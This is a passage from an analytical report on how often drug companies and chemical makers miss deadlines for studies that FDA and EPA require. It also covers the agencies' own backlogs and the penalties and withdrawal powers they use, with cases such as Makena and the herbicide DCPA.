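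Studies that a regulator no longer requires can also distort these measurements. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* followed obligations attached to cancer drugs in Europe and the United States until December 2018. The median delay was ten months in Europe and zero in the United States, but the American figure included five cases in which FDA had released the company from its obligation, and counted these as fulfilled on time. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* used a stricter definition. It counted a trial as late if it was unfinished at the agreed deadline, or if, after that date, FDA accepted it, FDA released the company, or the company withdrew the use of the drug.

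#### Pediatric studies since 2011

Two studies from 2025 examine pediatric requirements, the category with the worst figures. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, found 338 pediatric requirements for 166 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of these requirements, 222 were due by the end of 2024. Companies had completed 54 (24 percent) by the original deadline and 122 (55 percent) by the end of 2024. The researchers counted a study as complete once the company had sent in its report.

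They also checked the original deadlines, which FDA's figures leave out once the agency grants an extension. More than half of the 222 studies had received an extension or a replacement with a later deadline, which moved the deadline back by an average of 2.9 years. They estimated that companies should have finished 92 percent of the studies within ten years of a drug's approval, but companies had finished about 60 percent.

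Studies of whether a drug works in children were the slowest. Companies had completed 47 percent of those due, compared with 71 percent of studies that measure how a child's body handles a drug. Studies that measure how the body handles a drug usually need fewer children and less time, so the difference is consistent with recruitment being the main obstacle.

McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, counted the studies that had ever fallen behind, including those that later finished. Of 137 requirements for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019, 65 (47 percent) had been delayed at some point. The delayed studies took an average of 2.2 years longer than the others. Biologics again did somewhat better than conventional drugs, but in a group this small the difference could be due to chance. Both papers come from the same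 research center and cover some of the same drugs, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Confirmatory trials appear to have a better record. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* followed 52 confirmatory trials of drugs that FDA had selected for faster development and review because of promising early results. By January 2024, companies had fulfilled the requirement for 26 trials, usually within about two and a half years of approval. Five trials were delayed, and FDA had released companies from six. These drugs were of special interest to patients and companies, so confirmatory trials in general may have a worse record.

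### Why studies run late

One cause of delay is recruitment, which often becomes harder once a drug is on sale. The 2016 auditors quote one company's annual report: "Clearly, the enrollment is challenging and is behind schedule." A study can also fall behind before recruitment begins if the company and FDA disagree about its design. FDA's figures do not separate these causes, so a company that drafts a weak protocol gets the same label as one that is waiting for FDA's comments.

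Pediatric studies also start late because FDA often defers them until it has safety data from adults. The longer the wait, the more doctors get used to prescribing the drug to children without evidence, which makes enrollment even harder. By 2023, FDA had granted more than 700 extensions for pediatric studies.

Weak incentives probably contribute to delays as well. In 2006, the auditors found that FDA's only practical short-term remedies were letters and telephone calls. FDA can now fine a company that neglects a safety study, but as of 2025 the law barred it from fining one over a pediatric study. FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval if the company does not run the confirmatory trial diligently. The share of studies off schedule falls as the available penalty gets stronger, from pediatric studies to safety studies to confirmatory trials.

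This pattern is weak evidence that stronger sanctions produce faster studies, because children are harder to recruit than adults, and companies can plan a confirmatory trial before approval, when they know they will need one. The letters FDA sends about overdue pediatric studies are more direct evidence. McGonigle and Bourgeois found letters for 9 of the 65 delayed studies. Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still delayed a median of about four years after the letter. FDA can send such a letter only after a company misses its final deadline, and by then a study that never enrolled enough patients is hard to complete.

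Poor records weaken the incentives further, because FDA cannot press a company about a delay it has not noticed. In the 2006 audit, staff at 9 of 14 review divisions said the low priority given to monitoring was a moderate or major obstacle. Managers tracked deadlines for new applications but not for old commitments. One official compared finding the documents for a review to "looking for a needle in a haystack."

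Outsiders also have trouble counting overdue studies. FDA removes a study from its public database about a year after closing it, so McGonigle and colleagues had to use archived copies of the site. For 24 studies, they had to file a Freedom of Information Act request to learn the due date.

### What the late studies might have changed

A late study matters most if its result would have changed how doctors used the drug, and FDA's counts do not show which late studies would have done so. A late study of a drug that a thousand people take counts the same as one of a drug that ten million take. The counts also do not show how late each study is.

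The 2016 audit allows a rough estimate of how many safety label changes are delayed by overdue studies. Companies fulfilled 108 PMRs in fiscal year 2014, and FDA sought action after reviewing 58 of them. It asked for 32 changes to the safety information on labels and 27 to the information on how well a drug works. It also ordered one new study and changed one program for managing a drug's risks. If the 218 off-schedule safety studies of 2024 led to safety label changes at the same rate, 32 for every 108 studies, about 65 such changes would be delayed.

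That number could be too high or too low. The 108 studies included pediatric studies, which may lead to a different mix of changes. Late studies also differ from finished ones. Some are late because the side effect is so rare that the company cannot find enough cases, in which case the result might be reassuring. Others may be late because the company expects bad news and does not hurry to finish them.

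McGonigle and colleagues found one sign that unwelcome results take longer to reach doctors. When a pediatric study led FDA to approve a drug for children, the label changed on average 5.7 years after the drug's first approval, compared with 8.3 years when the study showed no benefit or raised a safety problem. Companies gain sales from the first kind of result and may lose them from the second, so they have reason to move more slowly on the second. But drugs that fail in children may also need longer trials, and the researchers had no information on why particular studies were late.

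Of the 117 drugs with a pediatric study due by the end of 2024, 53 still had no results from those studies on their labels. Doctors who prescribed those 53 drugs to children had to rely on evidence from adults, as they did before Congress required the studies.

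## When the regulator falls behind

Companies were late with many required drug studies, but the agencies have also fallen behind on both testing and reporting. EPA let thousands of section 8(e) notices pile up, and FDA was slow to review studies that companies had finished. EPA also issued far fewer test orders than it had planned, so companies had no duty to run the remaining tests.

### Notices that EPA stopped publishing

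For years EPA posted section 8(e) notices in ChemView after removing confidential details. It posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. Between January 2019 and November 2021 it posted only one, although companies sent at least 1,240, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals*. Those notices described harms such as cancer in people and animals, damage to the nervous system and chronic poisoning of honeybees.

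EPA explained that a single employee had done most of this work by hand and had retired in December 2018. The colleagues who might have taken over were busy making EPA's reviews of new chemicals more transparent, as a former administrator had promised a senator. Some of them worked on an online tool that lets companies follow their applications. EPA acknowledged giving this tool priority while it reduced and then stopped posting notices, but denied shifting money specifically from one to the other.

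EPA also pointed out that no law required it to publish the notices and that anyone could still request copies from its docket center. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents EPA scientists, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. EPA had not answered two months later (Crunden, 2022, *EPA's failure to disclose chemical health risks draws ire*). PEER sued in early January 2022, and EPA resumed posting on January 25.

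### Did anyone at EPA read them?

Two EPA scientists told The Intercept anonymously that the notices went into a "black hole." Staff had entered them only in an internal system that was hard to search, not in the databases that risk assessors used most. The scientists believed little or none of the information had reached the assessments EPA completed in those years, and one thought some assessments had probably reached the wrong conclusion. PEER's *EPA Tunes Out Industry's Chemical Safety Alarms* (2022) made a similar complaint on behalf of the scientists it represents.

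EPA rejected this account. It said that staff promptly reviewed each notice to decide how serious it was, and that cleared staff could see electronic notices as soon as they arrived. It also said that assessors routinely used the information, including to predict the toxicity of similar new chemicals. But it conceded that its internal system could be cumbersome.

A later announcement supports the scientists on one point. EPA (2025) said in October that it had eliminated a backlog of more than 3,000 notices awaiting review and routing. That was more than five years of notices at the average rate of 2022 to 2024, so part of the backlog probably dated from before 2022, when EPA said that it reviewed every notice promptly. Both statements could be true if staff gave each notice a quick first look and left the sorting for later. EPA has not explained the discrepancy.

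EPA said in the announcement that it had "processed" the notices, but this meant only that a team had checked them for relevant data, marked 920 as high interest and distributed those to staff across the agency. About 65 people now receive alerts about notices on subjects such as PFAS and pesticides, and an automated system sends weekly emails. EPA did not say how the team chose the 920, and it named no chemical that it would restrict, test or reassess as a result. By late June 2026 none of the 920 notices had led to a test order. Some may have informed risk evaluations, but EPA has reported no such case.

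The GenX case shows that publishing a notice is not enough either. DuPont had withheld its findings on PFOA, but it sent EPA 16 notices between 2006 and 2013 about GenX, the PFAS it introduced as a replacement. Its studies had found cancer and reproductive problems in laboratory animals. The studies were in ChemView, but EPA appeared to be unaware of them when The Intercept wrote about them in 2016. In October 2021 EPA published toxicity assessments that relied largely on DuPont's notices, the first of which it had received more than 15 years earlier. In the meantime, EPA had not acted on the notices, and GenX had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

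### Finished drug studies waiting for FDA

FDA's drug center audited its records of about 1,400 studies that it had required or requested between March 2008 and September 2013. Over half of its reviews of company submissions about these studies were late by FDA's own targets, including some that were still unfinished, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2015). The submissions included yearly progress reports as well as final results, so the figure is not the share of finished studies that FDA reviewed late.

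At the first review of the 2007 backlog, companies had sent final reports for 565 of the drug center's studies, but FDA had not yet closed them. Only 225 studies were delayed.

| Review of the 2007 backlog | Final report submitted, FDA has not closed the study | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| First (published 2009) | 565 | 225 |
| Second (March 2010) | 366 | 264 |
| Third (fiscal year 2010) | 197 | 223 |
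| Seventh (fiscal year 2014) | 30 | 73 |
| Seventeenth (end of 2024) | 9 | 14 |

In 2009, therefore, more of these studies were waiting for FDA review than were behind schedule because of a company. GAO reported that the unreviewed reports included confirmatory trials of drugs with accelerated approval. So FDA already had results that should have shown whether those drugs worked.

FDA's own backlog of submitted studies fell by almost two-thirds between the first and third yearly reviews, while the number of delayed studies hardly changed.

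FDA's headline figures don't show this kind of delay, because FDA counts a submitted study as on schedule however long the review takes. FDA aims to finish reviews within 12 months, but officials told GAO that this was an "aspirational goal" that depended on staffing.

Officials gave GAO two reasons for the problems with the records. The office that reviews new drugs was about 10 percent below its authorized staffing and had trouble recruiting specialists. Staff also had to meet the deadlines for new drug applications under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets FDA charge companies for its reviews. A company has much more reason to complain when FDA misses a deadline for reviewing its new drug than when FDA is slow to read a study that might add a warning to the label.

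FDA's database made matters worse because staff entered data by hand and the database did not automatically link a study to the letter that had required it. During the internal audit, staff updated or corrected the status of about 500 of the 1,400 studies. FDA could not tell how many of those changes were due to its own late reviews. By October 2015, FDA had not published its yearly counts for fiscal years 2013 and 2014, mainly because it was still correcting the data.

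Stricter procedures can also backfire. FDA tracks significant safety problems with marketed drugs in the same database. After it began requiring a structured review of each problem by several disciplines, staff entered about two-thirds fewer problems than in the year before. The drug center later found 144 problems that probably should have been entered.

The Department of Health and Human Services replied that FDA staff had put finding and acting on safety problems ahead of entering them in a database. That is a reasonable defense of poor records but a weaker one of leaving final reports unread, since those reports may reveal safety problems. Brennan (2016) reported in *FDA Lacks Reliable, Accessible Postmarket Data on Drugs, GAO Says* that Representative Rosa DeLauro, who had requested the audit, blamed a lack of resources and leadership.

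Over the next seven years, FDA began monthly data checks and added dedicated staff (both in 2018), added notices of review deadlines to the database (2022), and gave staff new dashboards (2023). GAO has closed both of its recommendations as implemented. Outsiders cannot tell from these steps how long a final report now waits.

### Test orders that EPA did not issue

In February 2024 EPA projected that it would issue about 14 test orders a year in fiscal years 2024 to 2026, about ten of them for PFAS. It issued one on NMeFOSE in March 2024, one on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate that October, and none in 2025. Prero, Culleen and colleagues wrote in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, a review by lawyers at seven firms, that the projected volume "has not materialized." EPA had planned to start with 24 PFAS but has ordered tests on only a handful, including two not among the original 24.

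The Vinyl Institute ruling made each later order take more work, but it cannot explain the whole shortfall. EPA was already far behind its projection when the ruling came, nine months into the three-year period.

In April 2025 EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised to carry out a testing strategy for PFAS, but Prero and colleagues found no update to the 2021 strategy and could not tell when orders would resume.

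The delay now threatens the next group of risk evaluations. In December 2024, EPA designated five chemicals as high priority, including vinyl chloride, whose history helped bring about TSCA. EPA must finish evaluating them by December 2027, or June 2028 with the extension. But it is unlikely to order tests until companies have submitted their existing studies, which are due in May 2027.

If EPA issued orders in July 2027 on the same timetable as its October 2024 order, reports on basic properties such as solubility would arrive between March and July 2028, and the animal studies would take years longer. EPA would have to evaluate the chemicals without most of the new data or miss its deadline again. It is already late at an earlier stage. Draft scopes were due within three months of designation, but by mid-2026 EPA had published one for only one of the five chemicals.

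A committee of federal agencies keeps a list of chemicals that it recommends for priority testing. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reported that EPA's Inspector General would complete a study of the extent to which the committee updates the list and addresses the chemicals on it.

### Fees and the position at the end of 2026

Since 2016 TSCA has let EPA charge companies for part of the cost of regulating them, up to about a quarter of the cost of the main activities. EPA set fees in 2018 and raised them in 2024. Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), written by the office that advises Congress, gives the figures:

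| | 2018 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's estimate of its yearly costs | $80.2 million | $146.8 million |
| Fees EPA expected to collect each year | $20.0 million | $36.7 million |
| Fee for notice of a new chemical | $16,000 | $37,000 |
| Total fee for a risk evaluation that EPA starts | $1.35 million | $4.29 million |

EPA actually collected much less, between $2.7 million and $5.5 million a year from fiscal year 2019 to 2024, except in 2021, when a new round of risk evaluations brought in $28.6 million. It expected $26.2 million for 2026, again mostly from new evaluations. But it was late with the scope documents for the five chemicals designated in 2024, and Beveridge & Diamond reported that it had lost the chance to collect fees on them before its authority to do so was due to expire on September 30. At the standard rate, those fees would have come to about $21 million, which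 EPA could have used to catch up.

Test orders bring EPA little fee revenue. At $11,650 each, 14 orders would produce about $163,000 a year, compared with $4.29 million from a single risk evaluation. The fees therefore give EPA almost no money for choosing chemicals to test, writing statements of need or reviewing study plans.

The stopgap budget signed on September 2 extended EPA's TSCA fee authority only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). House and Senate committees had drafted bills to renew it for about ten years and to amend other parts of TSCA, but Congress put the amendments off because elections were approaching.

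Senator Kevin Cramer told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) that the Senate draft aimed to improve the review of new chemicals. The House draft would have required EPA's yearly audit of the fee fund to include a count of the rules, orders and consent agreements on testing. That would have made a shortfall in orders easier to see, but it would not have required EPA to issue any.

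In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. National Law Review's *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) described renewal of the fees as still possible before the old Congress ended, but broader changes to the act as unlikely. If the authority to collect fees lapses, EPA will depend entirely on annual appropriations for this work, as it did before 2018.

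### Why the agencies fall behind

EPA has usually attributed its delays to a lack of money and staff. In 2021 it said that the TSCA program was underfunded and blamed the previous administration for not asking Congress for enough money. The 2016 amendments had added a great deal of work by requiring EPA to make a decision on every new chemical and evaluate existing ones by a deadline. In 2025, EPA's appropriation for the program and its expected fees totaled about $101 million, roughly $46 million less than EPA's estimate of the program's cost.

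Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, however. The appropriation rose from an average of $59.7 million a year from 2016 to 2022 to $96.4 million in 2025, but the backlog of notices kept growing over the last four of those years, and EPA issued no test orders in 2025. The Congressional Research Service also cautions that more funding may not speed up complex reviews.

Staffing may matter more than the total budget. Posting the notices depended on one person, and it stopped for three years when that person retired. EPA's workforce has since shrunk by about 20 percent from its level under the Biden administration, although some research staff have moved to the chemicals office to help with late assessments. The cuts came too late to have caused the earlier failures, but they make recovery harder.

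Confidentiality claims explain part of the delay in publishing notices, because someone had to remove the protected details first. Companies once routinely withheld even the chemical's name. In 2010 EPA began to review such claims and reject illegitimate ones, and the industry objected that this violated its intellectual property rights. Some observers, including Eve Gartner of the environmental law group Earthjustice, suspect that industry pressure led EPA to stop posting notices in 2019. The Intercept produced no document showing such pressure, and EPA gave a different reason. Confidentiality also can't explain why notices went unread inside EPA, where staff with clearance can see the full versions.

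Poor databases slowed both agencies, but the databases were poor partly because of the agencies' priorities. FDA took until 2023 to complete the improvements that followed the 2015 audit. EPA said it had plans to modernize its system but lacked the resources to carry them out.

Robert Sussman, a former EPA political appointee, thought the real issue was the priorities of EPA's leaders. There is good evidence for this, but not for blaming one party. EPA stopped posting notices under the first Trump administration and did not resume until a year into the Biden administration. Its backlog of unsorted notices grew mostly under Biden. The second Trump administration cleared the backlog but has issued no test orders. National Law Review's *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (2026) describes how both administrations also repeatedly postponed a separate rule that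 requires companies to report on their PFAS.

Under both parties, EPA fell behind on work that nobody outside the agency was waiting for. EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical, and the company that wants to sell it will press for an answer. A court-approved settlement also requires the agency to finish ten risk evaluations by the end of 2026. Section 8(e) sets a deadline for companies to send their notices but none for EPA to read them. EPA misses many of its legal deadlines, so a deadline for reading the notices would not guarantee a quick review, but it would give outsiders a date by which to judge the agency and possibly grounds to sue.

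Industry has pushed mainly for faster reviews of new chemicals. In September 2025 more than 100 trade groups asked Congress for timely reviews and stronger scientific standards, according to Chemical Processing's *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration* (2025). The American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act Improve TSCA Implementation Through Reauthorization of User Fees* supports renewing the fees, with "fiscal guardrails." The council's president, Chris Jahn, argues in SmartBrief's *TSCA at 10* that renewal alone would not solve the problem, because reviews have stalled and development is moving abroad. Companies have a legitimate complaint about waiting years for a decision that the law requires in 90 days. But if EPA moved staff from other work to meet that deadline, as it did to build the tracker, it could fall further behind on notices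 and test orders.

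## Penalties, suspension and withdrawal

When a company misses a deadline for a study or a report, EPA and FDA can fine it, publicize the missed deadline or stop it from selling the product, depending on the law. FDA sends public letters fairly often, but it has apparently never fined a company for a late study. Both agencies have taken years to stop sales of a product.

### Daily fines under TSCA

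A company that ignores a test order or withholds a section 8(e) notice can be fined up to $49,772, according to *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The maximum applies to each day of a violation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Yes, Inflation Affects Everything*. Agencies normally raise such amounts every January, but the 2025 figures still apply in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the price data they use. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) announced the freeze in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

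On paper, a company that ignored a single required test for a year could owe $18.2 million in daily fines. The quail study in the Vinyl Institute case would have cost less than six days of fines at the maximum rate.

In practice, EPA settles for much less than the maximum. It must consider how serious the violation was and whether the company can pay. DuPont's civil penalty was $10.25 million. Spread over the roughly 20 years in which EPA did not know about the 1981 blood tests, that is about $1,400 a day, when the maximum was at least $25,000 a day. EPA does not appear to publish a count of its fines for late or missing tests, so it is unclear how often it has imposed them.

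EPA can also ask a court to order a company to comply, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for knowing and willful violations. But an industrial chemical already on the market has no license that EPA could suspend. The manufacturer can generally keep selling it while EPA waits for a required study.

### FDA's fines for late safety studies

Section 303(f)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA fine a company that misses a deadline for a required safety study. eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* lists the current maximums as $377,701 for one violation and $1,510,803 for all the violations in one proceeding. If FDA notifies the company in writing and the violation continues, a steeper scale applies. The fine doubles every 30 days until it reaches a ceiling:

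| 30-day period after FDA's notice | Maximum fine for the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $377,701 | $377,701 |
| 2nd | $755,402 | $1,133,103 |
| 3rd | $1,510,803 | $2,643,906 |
| 6th | $1,510,803 | $7,176,315 |
| 11th | $1,510,803 | $14,730,330 |
| 12th | $377,693 | $15,108,023 |

The total cannot exceed $15,108,023 in one proceeding, so the fine stops growing after about a year of continued violation. A drug that sells $500 million a year brings in sales equal to the maximum fine in 11 days. The scale starts only when FDA sends its notice, so a company that is already five years late begins with the lowest fine.

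FDA can also treat the drug as misbranded, a term that normally refers to false or inadequate labeling. FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023) explains that a drug becomes misbranded if its maker violates the requirements for safety studies, and that shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is illegal. Read literally, the rule makes every sale unlawful until the company complies. Enforcing it that way would deprive patients of a drug that the agency still considers worth having.

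### The "good cause" defense

A company that misses a deadline has not broken the law if it can show good cause. FDA explained how it judges such claims in the same 2023 document, a draft guidance that binds neither the agency nor companies. FDA generally accepts an excuse only if the circumstance

- directly relates to the missed deadline;
- was outside the company's control;
- was something the company could not reasonably have anticipated when it agreed to the original timetable.

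The company has to meet all of these conditions. If it offers no explanation, FDA generally concludes that it has no good cause. FDA gives examples for each type of deadline:

| Missed deadline | Probably good cause | Probably not good cause |
|---|---|---|
| Final protocol | The company submitted a complete draft early, but FDA took too long to agree to it | The company lacks money or staff, or has bought the drug from another firm and did not know about the study |
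| Completion of the study | A new competing treatment or a newly discovered side effect makes patients harder to recruit | The company cannot find enough healthy volunteers for a simple study of how the body handles the drug |
| Final report | Unexpected trouble obtaining a drug delayed the study itself | The responsible employee left, or routine data analysis took too long |

Suppose the maker of the arthritis drug cannot find enough pregnant patients to study. It probably has an excuse if a better drug came on the market after the company agreed to the timetable and doctors switched their patients. It probably has no excuse if few women of childbearing age ever took its drug, because the company could have worked that out beforehand.

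The foresight condition deals sensibly with excuses that companies could have raised earlier. It is also likely to make them propose cautious timetables, because a company that allows itself an extra two years will seldom need an excuse. FDA reviews the proposed dates, but the company usually knows more about how quickly it can recruit participants.

FDA decides whether a company had good cause for missing a deadline only after the deadline has passed. A company can warn FDA earlier, and FDA can then tell it whether its reasons look sufficient. When FDA considers a penalty, it also looks at whether the company acted promptly to fix the problem and proposed a realistic new timetable.

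FDA's yearly figures use the original timetable, so they do not show which safety studies are lawfully late. The defense applies only to safety studies, and FDA handles late pediatric studies and confirmatory trials under other rules.

### Letters instead of fines

FDA first used its 2007 powers against an overdue study in a warning letter to Merck. Rodent studies of the diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet were 20 months behind schedule, and FDA told Merck that both drugs were misbranded, according to Citeline's *Merck’s Postmarketing Study Delays Prompt FDA To Unsheathe New Enforcement Power*.

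Few such letters followed. Mezher (2017) searched FDA's warning letters since 2012 and found only Merck's (*FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). In February 2019, FDA released one to Lymol Medical, which had not finished a study of the lead content of its sterile talc powder (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Warns Company for Failing to Complete Postmarket Requirement*). FDA also sent the drugmaker Perrigo an untitled letter, which is milder than a warning letter, over a required study of its testosterone gel. Perrigo had argued that the study "would pose an undue financial burden" and that its gel was in effect a generic. RAPS's *FDA Cites Perrigo for Missing Postmarketing Requirement* reports that FDA rejected both arguments and called the gel misbranded.

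An FDA spokesperson told Mezher in 2017 that the agency had never fined a company over a postmarketing requirement. No fine since then is publicly known. A settlement could have gone unnoticed, but companies have little reason to expect a fine. FDA has still said it intends to take enforcement action against companies that do not conduct required studies on time.

FDA says it gives companies a chance to correct a violation voluntarily before it imposes a penalty. That is reasonable when a company has merely fallen behind on paperwork. It works less well when a company gains from delay, because the company can wait for the letter before correcting the violation.

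### Public letters about pediatric studies

Congress relied on publicity to enforce the requirement for pediatric studies. If a company misses the deadline for a required study and has not asked in time for an extension or a waiver, FDA must send it a non-compliance letter. The company has 45 days to respond, and FDA then publishes the letter and any response. As of 2025, the law let FDA treat the drug as misbranded but barred it from fining the company or withdrawing the drug's approval over the missing study.

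FDA uses this sanction regularly. The agency gives a total of 207 on its web page FDA's *Non-Compliance Letters under 505B(d)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, where the latest letters date from August 2026. FDA also notes there whether it has since accepted the study, released the company or extended the deadline. Sorting three years of entries by outcome gives these results:

| Year of letter | Entries | Study fulfilled | Company released | Deadline extended | No outcome listed |
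|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 26 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 2024 | 36 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 2025 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Half of the entries from 2013 ended with a study that FDA accepted, although this took more than seven years for the antifungal drug Eraxis. The newer letters have had less time to take effect, but FDA had accepted studies for only four of the 54 entries from 2024 and 2025, all for antiviral drugs from two large companies, Genentech and Gilead. FDA extended the deadline for 16 entries, so the most common recorded effect of a letter was to prompt an extension request that the company should have made before the deadline.

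Some companies do not seem to mind the publicity. Eight of the 36 entries from 2024 show no response from the company. Salix received letters about its constipation drug Trulance in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The letters may concern different age groups, but FDA was still extending a deadline at the end of 2024. Many of the companies are small and little known to patients, and doctors are unlikely to check the list before prescribing.

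### Is withdrawal of an accelerated approval a credible threat?

Since FDA created the accelerated approval program in 1992, it has been able to withdraw these approvals through a faster procedure than for other approvals if the company does not run the confirmatory trial diligently or if the trial fails.

GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2009) found that in 17 years FDA had never used its power to withdraw a drug given accelerated approval, even when a company had left a study requirement unfulfilled for nearly 13 years. FDA granted 90 accelerated approvals between June 1992 and November 2008, 79 of them for cancer, HIV/AIDS or inhalation anthrax. It attached 144 confirmatory studies to these approvals and had closed 64 percent of them, including studies it had released companies from completing.

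That drug was midodrine, a treatment for people who become dizzy or faint when they stand up. FDA approved it in September 1996 because it raised patients' blood pressure when they stood. The company was supposed to show afterwards that patients also felt or functioned better. By 2009 it had not done so, and midodrine was still on sale. GAO recommended that FDA spell out when it would withdraw a drug, but FDA did not think this was necessary.

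In August 2010 FDA proposed to withdraw midodrine, the first time it had proposed withdrawing a drug because studies had not confirmed its benefit after accelerated approval. Patients and doctors objected, and within weeks FDA said the drug would remain available while companies collected more data.

Once a drug has been on sale for a time, patients believe in it and investors depend on it, whatever a trial later finds. The midodrine case illustrates this problem, which one person quoted in RAPS's *New Research Questions FDA's Reliance* called a "political nightmare". Before Congress gave FDA the power to fine, the head of FDA's Office of New Drugs said that the agency had never withdrawn a drug over unfinished studies. A critic named Lurie answered in FDAnews' *Critics* that companies knew this and therefore kept missing their deadlines.

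FDA was more willing to act when a trial had failed than when one was missing. In November 2011 it revoked its approval of Avastin for breast cancer, against the manufacturer's wishes, because later trials had not confirmed a sufficient benefit. The revocation came 11 months after FDA proposed it. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers.

The HHS Inspector General examined the program again in 2022 and found that 104 of 278 applications with accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. The auditors estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021, so a $15 million fine would be very small by comparison.

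#### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. Its history shows how long a withdrawal could take under the old procedure even when the confirmatory trial gave a clear answer:

- February 2011: FDA grants accelerated approval because the drug appeared to reduce births before 37 weeks.
- March 2019: the company announces that the confirmatory trial, in about 1,700 women, found no benefit for mothers or babies.
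- October 2019: FDA's outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal.
- October 2020: FDA's drug center proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing.
- October 2022: FDA holds the hearing, and its advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal.
- April 2023: FDA withdraws the approval.

Makena stayed on the market for four years after its confirmatory trial failed, including two and a half years after FDA proposed withdrawing it. The trial was already recruiting when FDA approved the drug, but most of the women who joined lived outside the United States, partly because American doctors were already prescribing it. The manufacturer then argued that the results might not apply to American patients. The early approval therefore slowed the trial and gave the company an argument against its result.

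#### The powers added in 2022

In December 2022, while the Makena decision was pending, Congress expanded FDA's powers through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. FDA can now require that a drug's confirmatory trial be under way before approval or by a set date afterwards. It must set the trial's conditions, which can include enrollment targets, by the day of approval. A company that does not run the trial diligently or report on its progress now commits a prohibited act, and FDA can take it to court.

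Congress also replaced the formal hearing in withdrawal cases. FDA must instead give the company its reasons, a chance to appeal in writing and a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate. It must also invite public comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the question.

The evidence so far consists mainly of individual cases. FDA first used the new procedure for Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, taking seven months compared with thirty for Makena. However, the manufacturer had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so few patients had a reason to protest.

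FDA's power to require confirmatory trials to start early has had a clearer effect. In March 2024 the agency declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron. Regeneron said the only obstacle was that its confirmatory trials had not enrolled enough patients. The company then met the enrollment target for one form of the disease, and FDA was reviewing its application again by February 2025. FDA rejected that application in July 2025 because of problems at a contractor's factory, but the trial was well under way by then.

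In January 2025 FDA proposed a definition of "under way" in another draft guidance. The trial should have begun enrolling patients and have a realistic completion date, and the company's plans should give FDA confidence that it will meet that date. Enrolling a single patient would not be enough if the rest of the plan was weak.

Withdrawal still took more than nine years for one drug that FDA had approved before the reform. FDA granted accelerated approval to Ocaliva, a treatment for a rare liver disease, in May 2016. The confirmatory trial stopped early, in part because patients could already get the drug from their doctors, and it did not show a benefit. Intercept, the manufacturer, took Ocaliva off the American market in September 2025 after FDA asked it to. FDA did not have to use the new procedure. The threat of it may have been enough, but FDA had often persuaded companies to withdraw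 drugs under the old law too.

FDA's count for fiscal year 2024 cannot settle the matter because it includes confirmatory trials from both before and after the reform, and recent trials have had little time to fall behind schedule.

### The herbicide DCPA

EPA can suspend a pesticide's registration if the company fails to deliver studies the agency has demanded, a sanction it lacks for industrial chemicals. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company may generally sell a pesticide only if EPA has registered it, and the company must be able to show at all times that the product deserves its registration. EPA can demand new studies of a registered pesticide through a data call-in. To suspend the registration, it has to show only that the company failed to comply, not that the pesticide is dangerous.

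DCPA, sold as Dacthal, is a weedkiller for crops such as broccoli, kale and onions. EPA already had signs by 1999 that it affected the thyroid gland in rats. EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024), together with the agency's announcements, gives most of the later history:

- 2013: EPA issues a data call-in to AMVAC, the only manufacturer. According to a copy of EPA's announcement from the Rutgers Pest Management Office, it demands more than 20 studies.
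- January 2016: a study comparing thyroid effects in adult animals and their young is due.
- May 2021: AMVAC submits a preliminary report on which doses to use in that study.
- April 2022: EPA gives notice that it intends to suspend the concentrated product from which AMVAC makes its weedkillers.
- August 2022: AMVAC submits the thyroid study.
- May 2023: EPA finishes an assessment of people's exposure.
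- August 2023: after a hearing, EPA suspends the concentrated product because other studies are still missing.
- November 2023: EPA lifts the suspension after AMVAC supplies enough data.
- December 2023: AMVAC's voluntary cancellation of most of its DCPA products becomes final.
- April 2024: AMVAC tells EPA that it has stopped selling the remaining weedkiller until EPA approves new labels.
- August 6, 2024: EPA announces an emergency suspension of every DCPA product.
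- August 29, 2024: EPA publishes AMVAC's request to cancel the remaining registrations.
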